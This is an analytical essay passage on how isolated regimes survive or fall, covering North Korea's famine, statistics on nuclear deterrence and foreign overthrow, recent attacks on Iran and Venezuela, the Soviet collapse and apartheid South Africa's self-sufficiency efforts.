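From the mid-1950s, North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, made juche (usually translated as self-reliance) the state's guiding idea, but the economy was never self-reliant. In 1954, as the country rebuilt after the Korean War, grants from communist allies supplied roughly a third of government revenue. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union accounted for more than half of North Korea's trade. It sold North Korea oil, machinery and coal for steelmaking cheaply or on credit it had little hope of recovering.

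A country can appear self-sufficient in one product by importing what it needs to make it, as North Korea did with grain. North Korea is mountainous and cold and has little good farmland, so the government used tractors, electric irrigation pumps and large amounts of chemical fertiliser to grow its own grain. It therefore imported less rice but more of the fuel and spare parts that kept the fertiliser plants, tractors and power stations running.

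In 1991 Moscow began to demand that North Korea pay for imports in hard currency at world prices. By 1993 imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their level in the late 1980s. China became the main supplier, providing around three-quarters of North Korea's imported fuel and two-thirds of its imported food, but then it cut its grain sales too. Harvests fell as fertiliser ran short and pumps stopped. The government had begun urging people to eat two meals a day even before floods in 1995 and 1996 turned the shortage into a famine. The more careful estimates are of 600,000 to one million deaths, about 3 to 5 per cent of the population. The government could have prevented many of these deaths by buying grain or accepting help sooner.

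North Korea got through its 1990s famine with foreign help, though it is often cited as proof that an isolated regime can survive anything. China kept sending oil and food. From 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan sent food aid, and under a 1994 agreement the United States also supplied heavy fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. These enemies of the regime helped keep the country going because they feared war, a flood of refugees or loose weapons more than they wanted the regime gone.

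AI labour would probably not have prevented North Korea's famine. The country already had engineers and a disciplined workforce but lacked oil, coking coal and good land, and extra skill could hardly have made up for losing most Soviet supplies within two or three years.

### Why heavy losses need not topple rulers

Economic loss threatens rulers when it hurts people who can remove them. Jefferson's embargo hurt merchants and farmers who had votes, newspapers and representatives in Congress. North Korea's famine fell hardest on industrial towns in the north-east, far from the capital, where people had no legal way to organise. A hungry family there was better off trading on a black market or crossing into China than joining a protest that would probably get its members shot.

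The government could also decide who went short. In Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens points out that foreign income that reaches the top can buy the loyalty of the people a dictator depends on. North Korea once earned such money from drugs and forged currency, and now gets it from cybertheft and trade with Russia. Even amounts that are small relative to the national economy can pay the officers and officials who matter. Hamas's income from the tunnels worked in much the same way.

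None of this made the Kim family safe. Kim Jong Il, who succeeded his father in 1994, reportedly faced an attempted military coup and several assassination plots. The markets that kept people alive also weakened the state's control over them and let in outside news, and his son later spent years bringing the markets back under party control. Nuclear weapons probably do not explain how the regime survived the famine, since North Korea did not test one until 2006 and the dangers came mostly from within.

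Albania's rulers had a similar system of informers, camps and closed borders, yet they gave way after far fewer deaths. Part of the reason may be what each elite expected to happen if it gave way. Albanian communists could rename their party, stand in elections and hope to return to government, as they did in 1997. North Korean officials had watched West Germany absorb East Germany in 1990, and could expect South Korea, which was far richer and claimed the same nation, to absorb their state. They therefore had more reason to stay united and use lethal force. North Korea's neighbor China also wanted the regime to last, while Albania had no patron by 1990.

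Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. But if having a patron mattered, North Korea survived partly because it was less self-sufficient than Albania. Its survival is evidence that a regime can endure terrible economic losses, but much weaker evidence that autarky makes this possible.

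## Nuclear weapons and protection from foreign overthrow, 1945 to 2026

No foreign army has ever overthrown a nuclear-armed government, and this is the usual evidence that nuclear weapons protect regimes. But foreigners seldom overthrow governments of any kind, and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so their governments might have avoided overthrow partly by luck. North Korea's rulers survived the famine of the 1990s, but they had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, so their survival is little evidence of how much the bomb adds to a regime's safety.

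### How often foreigners overthrow governments

Political scientists call it foreign-imposed regime change when one state removes another's government or leader, whether by invasion or by covert means such as backing a coup. Alexander Downes, who has written a book on the subject, counts 120 successful cases between 1816 and 2008. According to a review of the book, World BEYOND War's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, the United States took part in 33 of them, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Prussia or Germany in 14 and France in 11. Honduras lost a government this way eight times and Afghanistan six. World BEYOND War, which campaigns against all wars, considers the list far too selective, so 120 may be an undercount.

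Covert attempts at regime change often fail. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke found about 65 covert American attempts during the Cold War, and only about four in ten brought the American-backed side to power. Even a successful regime change may disappoint the intervener. Hashimoto's *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* reviews a joint study by Downes and O'Rourke, covering the end of the Napoleonic Wars to 2000, of whether relations between the intervener and the target improved after a regime change. A Cato Institute survey of the research notes that they rarely did. These poor results may help explain why so many weak and widely hated governments have never faced an invasion.

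The yearly risk is the 120 cases divided by the number of state-years, where a state-year is one country existing for one year. Standard lists of sovereign states contain roughly 15,000 state-years for this period, so the risk was about 0.8 per cent a year.

### Whether the nuclear states were lucky

Suppose nuclear weapons gave no protection, and every government faced the same yearly risk r of foreign overthrow. A government then avoids foreign overthrow in a given year with probability 1 − r. The probability of no overthrows in N state-years of nuclear-armed government is (1 − r)ᴺ, which is approximately exp(−rN) when r is small.

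By 2026, countries had held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years. This counts most countries from their first nuclear test, India and Pakistan from their 1998 tests, Israel from about 1967, and South Africa from about 1979 to 1990. If foreigners had overthrown nuclear-armed governments at a rate of 0.8 per cent a year, the expected number of overthrows would be about four, and the chance of none would be exp(−4), or about 2 per cent. On these figures, luck looks like a poor explanation for the absence of any overthrows.

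But the 0.8 per cent rate comes mostly from years before the bomb existed or from a world with many fewer states. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) is a better source for the nuclear age. It records how autocracies ended between 1946 and 2010, and its data cover 280 regimes in countries of more than a million people, over 4,587 country-years. According to *all_gwf_periods*, an online guide to the data, the most common endings were military coups (77 regimes), elections (59), popular uprisings (38) and insurgencies (17), while 57 regimes were still in power at the end of 2010.

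That leaves 32 regimes. Some fell to foreign invasion, and others ended when the rulers changed the rules. If foreigners had ended all 32, the risk of foreign overthrow would have been 0.7 per cent a year, but the true number must be much lower. A quick look through the list shows eight regimes that plainly fell to a foreign army or to the threat of one about to land: South Vietnam in 1975, Cambodia, Uganda and the Central African Republic in 1979, Panama in 1989, Haiti in 1994, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Eight cases imply a risk of about 0.17 per cent a year.

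| Basis for the yearly risk | r | Chance of no overthrow in 500 state-years | Chance in 175 autocratic state-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downes's cases, 1816–2008 | 0.80% | 2% | 25% |
| Autocracies, 1946–2010, all 32 remaining endings | 0.70% | 3% | 29% |
| Autocracies, 1946–2010, eight clear cases | 0.17% | 42% | 74% |

The last column includes only the years in which an autocracy had nuclear weapons, mostly in the Soviet Union, Russia, China and North Korea, because the immunity claim is mainly about dictatorships. At the lowest rate, nuclear-armed autocracies would have had about a three-in-four chance of no foreign overthrows even if their weapons had given them no protection.

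The calculation also wrongly assumes that countries acquired nuclear weapons more or less at random. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France account for 76 of the 153 entries in Downes's list of interveners (several states can take part in one case). They were strong enough to overthrow other governments, in some cases long before 1945, and the United States was already unlikely to be occupied in 1944, before it had nuclear weapons. Comparing such countries with the average state therefore exaggerates how much the weapons protected them.

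Some countries wanted the bomb because they were in danger. Pakistan's military government fell in 1971 after India invaded East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and Pakistan began its weapons programme within weeks. Israel and North Korea also had enemies who might have destroyed them. The survival of these three is better evidence that the bomb protects regimes than the survival of the United States, but together they have had nuclear weapons for only about 107 state-years. If each had faced a 1 per cent risk of foreign overthrow per year, the chance of all three surviving would be about 34 per cent.

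So the fact that no nuclear-armed regime has been overthrown from abroad is weak statistical evidence for nuclear deterrence. The case for deterrence depends much more on the logic of retaliation and on what has happened to particular countries with and without the weapons.

### How much longer a protected regime would last

Even perfect protection from foreign overthrow would add little to the life of an average autocracy. If a regime runs a constant yearly risk h of ending, and a share f of it comes from outside, removing that share raises its expected life from 1/h years to

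1 / [h(1 − f)] = (1/h) × 1/(1 − f).

The protection therefore multiplies expected life by 1/(1 − f). Of the 223 autocracies in the data that had ended by 2010, foreigners ended at most 32, so f is at most 14 per cent and the factor at most 1.17. The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, and a factor of 1.17 would raise that to about 16. Counting only the eight clear cases of foreign overthrow, f is just under 4 per cent and the gain is about six months.

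These figures probably understate what outsiders did. Foreign governments helped arrange some of the coups, and defeat abroad brought down some regimes that formally ended in other ways. Argentina's military rulers lost the Falklands War in 1982 and gave way to an elected government the next year. The Greek colonels fell in 1974, days after provoking a Turkish invasion of Cyprus. If foreigners had also been decisive in a quarter of the 77 coups, f would be about 12 per cent and the factor about 1.14. But a nuclear arsenal probably would not deter a foreign government from secretly paying officers to stage a coup.

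Data covering a longer period show more regimes ended by outsiders. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 to 2016. Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves were the most common causes of breakdown, but war between states was the fourth most common and foreign intervention the fifth. Regimes fell to war most often around the time of Napoleon and at the end of the Second World War.

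Part of the difference comes from how the sources define a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues count new regimes after the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and the CIA-backed coup of 1953. But wars between great powers also became much rarer after 1945, perhaps partly because of nuclear weapons. If such wars returned, f would rise, and protection from them would be worth more than the post-war data imply.

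An average also hides large differences between countries. Bolivia and Ghana had repeated coups, but few foreign governments wanted to invade them. A regime with a hostile superpower might face half its total risk of overthrow from abroad, and removing that half would double its expected time in power. Most governments that have sought nuclear weapons since the 1960s probably saw themselves in a similar position.

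### Four governments without the bomb

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and inspectors had dismantled its programme in the 1990s. The invaders took Baghdad in three weeks, ending Saddam Hussein's regime, and then banned his Baath Party and disbanded the army. Iraqi authorities hanged Saddam in 2006.

Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up a nuclear programme that was still years from producing a weapon. When Libyans rose against him in 2011, NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months while rebels fought them on the ground. The rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October. Foreign air power was probably decisive, since his troops were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when the bombing began. Nuclear weapons might well have kept NATO out, though Gaddafi would still have faced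 the uprising.

The American raid on Venezuela removed the president and changed the regime's policies but, at least at first, left the regime in power. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within days, and the ruling party and army remained in place. Over the next few weeks her government released some political prisoners and gave foreign companies more access to the oil industry, both of which Washington wanted.

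Israel and the United States attacked Iran much more heavily. In June 2025 they bombed its nuclear sites, and Israeli strikes killed several of its top commanders. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had ruled since 1989. According to The Irish Times' *Khamenei is gone but Iran's system is built to endure* (2026), a strike on a meeting in Tehran also killed about 30 key officials, including the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime. President Donald Trump said the long-term American aim was regime change.

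Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later, but Iranians have seen nothing of him. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in July that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. By the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, six members of the Supreme National Security Council were making the biggest decisions together. Four of the six are serving or former commanders. Clerics have lost some of their influence, and for the first time in decades the intelligence minister is not a cleric.

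Whether Iran still has the same regime depends on how much change counts as a new one. Geddes and colleagues consider a regime over when the rules change about which group can supply the leaders. By that test the Islamic Republic has probably survived, because the men in charge belonged to its elite before the war and Mojtaba Khamenei still formally rules. Djuve and colleagues set a lower threshold and might eventually record a new regime if the commanders' power becomes permanent. Iran has already failed to meet the strict definition of immunity, which also rules out forced change.

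The conflict was still unresolved in early November 2026. Ynetnews' *Iran-US talks stall as Arab states warn Tehran against infrastructure attacks* described stalled negotiations, an American naval blockade of Iranian ports and a closed Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Several Iranian sources thought American military action was now more likely than an agreement.

In the data of Geddes and colleagues, dictatorships survived the dictator's fall about half the time. Their later book, *How Dictatorships Work*, adds that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated power in his own hands. Khamenei had a great deal of power, but the Guards, the clergy and the civil administration could all work without him.

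Hindustan Times' *Khamenei’s death shakes Islamic Republic, Iran switches to survival mode* reported that senior Iranian officials appeared to have spent the months since the June 2025 strikes preparing for another war and for Khamenei's possible assassination. Iran had no organised opposition ready to take over, and human rights groups estimated that security forces had killed more than 7,000 people during protests in January.

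Soldiers hostile to the regime captured the capital in Iraq and Libya, but not in Venezuela or Iran. Outsiders can evidently kill or kidnap a leader with aircraft and a small raiding force, but they have needed an army, their own or someone else's, to end a regime determined to stay. A government without nuclear weapons therefore already has some protection if it is hard to occupy and its enemies don't want to send ground troops.

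A regime that tries to improve on that protection by building a bomb may be in more danger until it is finished, because the programme gives enemies a reason to attack before there are any weapons to deter them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran were largely about its nuclear programme.

### North Korea's deterrent

North Korea got through that dangerous period. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. Also in 2017, it launched missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Independent estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. When NATO began bombing Libya in 2011, a North Korean spokesman said that the Americans had tricked Gaddafi into disarming so they could attack him.

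North Korea has also tried to make its weapons protect its ruler, not only its territory. A law of September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces. The obvious purpose is to deter foreigners from killing Kim Jong Un in the hope that his generals would then do nothing. No outsider can know whether North Korean officers would carry out such an order with their leader dead and their own families at risk. But anyone planning a raid like the one on Caracas would have to consider that they might, unless the planners also had a near-certain way to destroy the arsenal. Some analysts fear that AI could one day provide one.

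It is still hard to say how much of North Korea's safety comes from the bomb. The regime survived the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test. It had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and from 1961 a defence treaty with China. In 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 31 men on board, and the United States did not retaliate. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which was producing plutonium, but held back, partly because a war could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul.

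The twenty years since North Korea's first test are also a short period for judging whether nuclear weapons protect the regime. Even if it had faced a 2 per cent risk of foreign overthrow every year, it would have had about a 67 per cent chance of surviving all twenty. The weapons may matter most if the regime loses its other protections. China could decide that North Korea is not worth defending, or South Korea could find a way to destroy most of the North's artillery in the first hours of a war. In either case, a few surviving warheads would still make an invasion very risky.

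### Attacks on nuclear states

Several countries have attacked a nuclear-armed state without provoking a nuclear response. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in Sinai and on the Golan Heights, although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which retook them ten weeks later. In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India found Pakistani soldiers in mountain positions on its side of the line that divides Kashmir. Hundreds of soldiers died in the fighting around the town of Kargil before Pakistan withdrew.

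In all three wars, the attackers had limited aims and fought over land that was disputed or far from the defender's main cities. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, mainly wanted to get a foothold across the Suez Canal and force Israel to negotiate over Sinai. Britain could hardly have justified destroying Buenos Aires over islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants.

Ukraine's advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is harder to explain this way. The territory was undisputedly Russian, and Russian officials had been hinting at nuclear war for more than two years. Ukraine said it took nearly 500 square miles, and it held part of that until the spring of 2025. Russia relied on conventional forces, including North Korean troops, to drive the Ukrainians out. It also did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones damaged some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. The Ukrainian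 force in Kursk was never large enough to threaten Moscow, and a nuclear strike would have risked war with NATO and the anger of China, Russia's most important partner.

Two nuclear-armed rivals may even feel freer to fight small wars, because each expects the other to stop short of a large one. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Of these wars, Kargil is the best example, since Pakistan's generals seem to have counted on their new weapons to limit India's response. India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control but retook most of the peaks by force.

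A limited defeat can still endanger a government at home. Kargil worsened a quarrel between Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and in October 1999 the army overthrew Sharif. Pakistan's nuclear weapons could not protect him from a coup, and the army controlled them anyway.

### Whether nuclear threats can force concessions

A regime under sanctions or a blockade might hope to end them by threatening other states with its nuclear weapons. This is compellence, the use of threats to make another state do something, whereas deterrence uses threats to keep it from acting. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give something up in public and may suspect that the next demand will be larger.

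Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are of little use for coercing other states. In earlier work, they examined about 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another, and found that nuclear-armed states got what they wanted about 20 per cent of the time, and other states about 32 per cent. Their explanation is that few targets believe a state would use nuclear weapons merely to gain territory or win a policy concession, since doing so would bring worldwide condemnation and might ruin what it wanted.

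The lower success rate does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. A weak country may give in to a nuclear power before it receives an explicit threat, and the data would not include that success. The recorded threats would then be aimed at countries that are unusually unwilling to give in.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, thinks nuclear weapons do help in a crisis, at least for the side that has more of them. In a 2013 article he studied 26 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic aims in 14 pairs, or 54 per cent, and the side with the smaller one in 5, or 19 per cent. He sees a crisis as a contest over who will run the greater risk of war. Both sides would suffer horribly in a nuclear exchange, but the one that expects to suffer less can hold out longer.

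Twenty-six pairs is a small sample, and the side with more warheads often had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but its navy controlled the waters around Cuba. President Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the Soviet retreat was partly a trade. Some of the successes Kroenig counts may also be examples of deterrence, since a state can achieve its aims in a crisis by keeping what it already had.

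Kroenig and his critics are partly answering different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, while Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones. A larger arsenal could help a state in a confrontation with another nuclear power even if nuclear threats were useless for extracting concessions from anyone else.

Neither view much supports the idea that a modest arsenal makes a regime immune to coercion. If Kroenig is right, a regime with 50 warheads could probably prevent an invasion by a country with thousands, but it might still have to back down in other disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings are more reassuring for such a regime, because they imply that its enemies' nuclear threats would not be very credible either. But the regime could not use nuclear threats to end its economic isolation. The United Nations Security Council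 imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of the country's first nuclear test in 2006, and has not lifted them despite five more tests and many threats.

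## The end of Soviet and apartheid rule, 1985 to 1994

The Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, the largest arsenal any country has had. South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s, and no neighbour's army could have reached Pretoria. Few regimes have been safer from invasion. But the Soviet Communist Party lost power in August 1991, and by the end of that year the state had broken up into fifteen countries. In South Africa, the white government negotiated its own replacement and lost an election in April 1994, while the state kept its borders and most of its officials.

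Foreigners put heavy pressure on the Soviet and apartheid regimes but removed neither. People still disagree about how much that pressure contributed to their fall, and about how much a regime would gain from an army and an economy that needed fewer people.

### Soviet decline and the cost of keeping up

The Soviet economy grew fast until about 1960 and then slowed for twenty-five years. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, date a sharp turn for the worse to the mid-1970s. Growth halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Even a slightly smaller gap can add up over two decades. Britain lagged Germany by 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913, and its economy grew by 56 per cent in that time while Germany's grew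 by 90.

The Soviet Union also started with a smaller economy. Even on the CIA's figures, which most economists consider too generous, its output never passed 57 per cent of American output, so it had to spend a larger share to match the American military. Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defence spending at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP in the early 1980s, and call this at least four times the American share. An essay in American Affairs puts it at only twice. The United States spent roughly 6 per cent of its GDP on defence at the time, so the true ratio was probably closer to three. The Soviet government also subsidised its allies in eastern Europe, sending them oil and raw materials in return for goods that were mostly too shoddy to sell anywhere else.

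Brooks and Wohlforth add a way that isolation hurt the Soviet Union that earlier writers had missed. From the late 1970s, new technology became so expensive to develop that Western and Japanese firms began sharing the work through alliances and spreading production across several countries. By one count, such alliances in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Soviet firms took no part. Western governments restricted what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc, and Soviet law did not allow foreign investment until 1987. That year Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American ones nearly 8.7 million. Spying was a poor substitute for taking part in these alliances, and Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer in the 1980s, later recalled agents' frustration when Soviet industry could not use what they had stolen.

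The Soviet Union's largely closed economy lost ground, although no one attacked it, because its rivals were learning from one another. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024) likewise counts the Soviet Union among the great powers that failed to adapt when the sources of national strength changed.

But falling behind does not force a government to give way. Gorbachev at first raised military spending and stepped up the war in Afghanistan, expecting faster economic growth to pay for both. He turned to large one-sided concessions only in 1988, as the budget worsened, and that December he announced a cut of half a million troops.

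Brooks and Wohlforth tested whether economic pressure or Gorbachev's ideals drove this change by looking at officials who did not share his ideals. If the ideals were decisive, these men should have fought the new policy. They objected to particular concessions, but few proposed a general alternative. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, who later joined a coup against Gorbachev, said the country had lacked the power to oppose the United States and its allies. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission for military industry, told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water", referring to a treaty to reduce nuclear arms. Memories of a lost cause are often unreliable, but most of these officials blamed Gorbachev for ruining the country, so they had a motive to claim that it could have carried on.

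English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that this account neglected the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, whose beliefs had their own influence. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) answered in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* that they had claimed only that decline made retreat the most likely response. English accepts that the Soviet Union was badly overextended, but they still disagree about how likely other responses were, such as muddling through or a more aggressive foreign policy, and one case cannot settle that. Brooks and Wohlforth explain why Moscow gave up its rivalry with the West, but do not claim to explain the Soviet collapse.

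### Grain, oil and foreign loans

Yegor Gaidar, who was acting prime minister of Russia in 1992, thought the Soviet collapse could be told as a story about grain and oil. In *The Soviet Collapse*, he begins with Stalin's seizure of the peasants' farms, from which Soviet agriculture never recovered. The state's grain supply stayed at about 65 million tonnes a year from the late 1960s, while the cities grew by 80 million people. Russia was the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union came to import more grain than Japan and China combined.

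Foreigners did not want Soviet machinery, so the government paid for the grain largely with oil. Output from new fields in western Siberia rose twelvefold in twelve years. When bread ran short, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, would telephone the head of the Siberian oil company and ask for another three million tonnes above the plan. By 1975 new wells were yielding less, but high prices hid the problem for another decade.

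In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop limiting its oil production to keep prices up. By the summer of 1986 oil cost less than half what it had the previous autumn. Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. This is probably too high, since Western estimates put total Soviet hard-currency earnings from oil in the early 1980s at around $15 billion a year. But even half of Gaidar's figure would have hurt a government that had little else to sell.

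Gaidar describes three ways the Soviet leaders could have closed the gap. They could have made eastern Europe pay hard currency for its oil, but they would probably have lost the bloc. They could have cut food imports and put the cities on wartime rations. Or they could have cut the arms industry, on which whole towns depended. Any of these would have angered people able to threaten the leadership, so it borrowed instead. In 1989 it tried to raise a large loan from 300 banks, but only five would take part. After that it had to ask Western governments for money, and Gorbachev believed he needed $100 billion.

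Western governments attached political conditions to their loans. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence the year before. By Gaidar's account, Western governments told Moscow that it could do as it liked in its own country but would get no loans. Lenders could thus discourage a crackdown that no Western army would have dared to prevent.

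City Journal's *Collapse of an Empire* objects that Gaidar credits only economic forces. Cheap oil was also just one of the economic causes. The Soviet budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 11 per cent in 1989, partly because Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign cut vodka revenue and his reforms let factories raise wages. Debt crises are common, and regimes usually survive them. Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, cites data on 69 countries, of which 46 per cent had at least one sovereign debt crisis between 1900 and 2011 and 94 per cent had a period of runaway inflation. Fewer than 7 per cent of the cases led to a coup attempt or mass revolt.

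### Gorbachev's reforms and the national revolts

The historian Stephen Kotkin attributes the Soviet collapse mainly to the leaders' own decisions. According to Inquiries Journal's *Book Review* of his *Armageddon Averted*, he believes the elite could have kept the system going for decades if it had wanted to. Schwarz (2002), in a review also titled *Armageddon Averted*, explains how Gorbachev's reforms brought the system down on this view. Gorbachev sincerely believed in socialism and hoped to make it humane, as Czechoslovak reformers had tried to do in 1968. He relaxed censorship, a policy called glasnost, and then allowed contested elections. He also weakened the party apparatus, which had held the country together.

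Beissinger writes in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* that a poll of Western specialists in 1987 would have found that nearly all of them thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to break up.

Once people could criticise the party in public, they could also demand independence. Liber (2003) describes how mass nationalist movements appeared in the Baltic republics in the summer and autumn of 1988, then in Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine, and finally in Russia, each encouraging the next. The fall of the communist governments in eastern Europe in autumn 1989 showed Ukrainians and others that Moscow might let them go. In June 1990 Russia's own parliament declared the republic sovereign by 907 votes to 13. Beissinger (2009), in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, argues that nationalism did much to determine how communism collapsed,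 whereas many histories treat it as a consequence of the collapse.

By early 1991, in Beissinger's view, nobody could have restored the union. Most of the elite was unwilling to use violence on the scale required, and the army resented being used repeatedly as a police force. On 18 August a group that included Yazov and the head of the KGB confined Gorbachev to his holiday house, and the next morning it sent tanks into Moscow. Russia's elected president, Boris Yeltsin, refused to submit and rallied a crowd around the parliament building. Officers balked at storming it, and no one in command insisted. Three young men had died by the time Yazov ordered the troops out on 21 August.

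For those three days the plotters probably controlled the world's largest nuclear arsenal, since they had cut Gorbachev off from his launch equipment and the defence minister was one of them. The weapons did not help them get troops to attack the parliament. On 1 December about nine in ten Ukrainian voters chose independence, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

### Testing the explanations

The order in which the republics rebelled counts against a purely economic explanation. The Baltic republics rebelled first, although they were the richest in the union and shortages had not yet reached their worst. They had gained the freedom to discuss how Stalin annexed them in 1940 only a few years earlier. Hunger does not explain the crowds in Tallinn in 1988, though it may have made Muscovites lose faith in Gorbachev in 1991.

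Other communist governments show how much a regime's survival depended on its willingness to kill. In June 1989 China's leaders sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing, killed at least hundreds of people, and stayed in power. Western governments suspended loans but resumed most of the lending within a few years. North Korea's rulers later lost a far larger share of their trade and kept control through a famine. So a more ruthless Soviet leadership might have accepted the loss of Western credit and survived for a time. It would have been in a weaker position than China's leaders, who had a fast-growing economy and a mostly rural population that could feed itself.

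Soviet force did work in some places. Azerbaijan stayed in the union after troops shot their way into Baku in January 1990, and Beissinger thinks it would otherwise have been leaving. But Gorbachev was not alone in his reluctance to use force. In 1980 and 1981 Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo ruled out invading Poland to suppress the trade union Solidarity, although oil prices were then near their peak. Its members, who had no romantic ideas about reform, thought the country could not afford another intervention.

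The explanations differ in how much they depend on outsiders. The argument from relative decline depends on them most, because a Soviet Union alone in the world could have grown slowly without falling behind anyone. Gaidar's account also depends on foreigners, but most of them were farmers, oil producers and bankers pursuing their own interests. Kotkin's depends on them least directly, but foreigners can still help change a ruler's mind without trying to. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, nearly every memoir by a Soviet reformer describes the shock of learning how well people in the West lived or how far ahead Western weapons were.

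Foreign competition and debt probably made some large change of course likely by the late 1980s, but they did not make glasnost, contested elections or the restraint shown during the August 1991 coup inevitable. Without those reforms and that restraint, the Communist Party might have withdrawn from Afghanistan and the arms race and gone on governing a poorer country.

### South Africa's bombs, fuel and weapons

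The South African government prepared for isolation much more deliberately. Under apartheid, a white minority of about one person in seven monopolised national power and dictated where black people could live and work. By the 1970s Arab states were refusing to sell the country oil, and in 1977 the United Nations Security Council made its arms embargo mandatory.

Sasol, a company the government had founded in 1950, made petrol from coal with the Fischer–Tropsch process, which Germany had used in the Second World War. It began running two large new plants in the early 1980s, after the Iranian revolution had cut off South Africa's main source of crude oil. Sasol then met perhaps a third of the country's demand for liquid fuel. Traders supplied most of the rest and charged extra for evading the embargo. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that South Africa had paid 22 billion rand more than normal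 for its oil between 1973 and 1984.

Armscor, the state arms company, supplied most of the army's needs by the mid-1980s. Its G5 howitzer could outrange almost any gun that South African troops were likely to face, and the country began to export weapons. But the G5 drew on designs by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull, and Israelis helped Armscor rebuild old French fighter aircraft. South Africa could not afford to develop a modern fighter of its own. Like Germany in the 1930s, it had replaced the easiest imports but still depended on other countries for those that were hardest to replace.

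South Africa's bombs used highly enriched uranium in a simple design like that of the Hiroshima bomb, and aircraft would have carried them. The government intended them mainly to put pressure on Western governments rather than to drop them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to tell Western governments privately that it had the bomb and, if they did nothing, to announce it or test one. It hoped that the United States would step in to prevent a nuclear war in Africa. It never had to try the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

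### Revolt, debt and the war in Angola

In September 1984 a revolt broke out in the black townships south of Johannesburg. People were angry about rents and a new constitution that gave seats in parliament to the Indian and mixed-race minorities but none to the black majority. The revolt spread across the country, and more than 2,000 people had died by the end of 1986.

The unrest frightened South Africa's creditors. The country owed about $24 billion abroad, much of it in loans it had to renew every few months. At the end of July 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans, and other banks did the same. In August Botha gave a speech that offered very little of the major reform foreigners had expected, and the rand fell to about 35 American cents. The government closed the currency and stock markets for several days and froze repayments on some $14 billion of debt.

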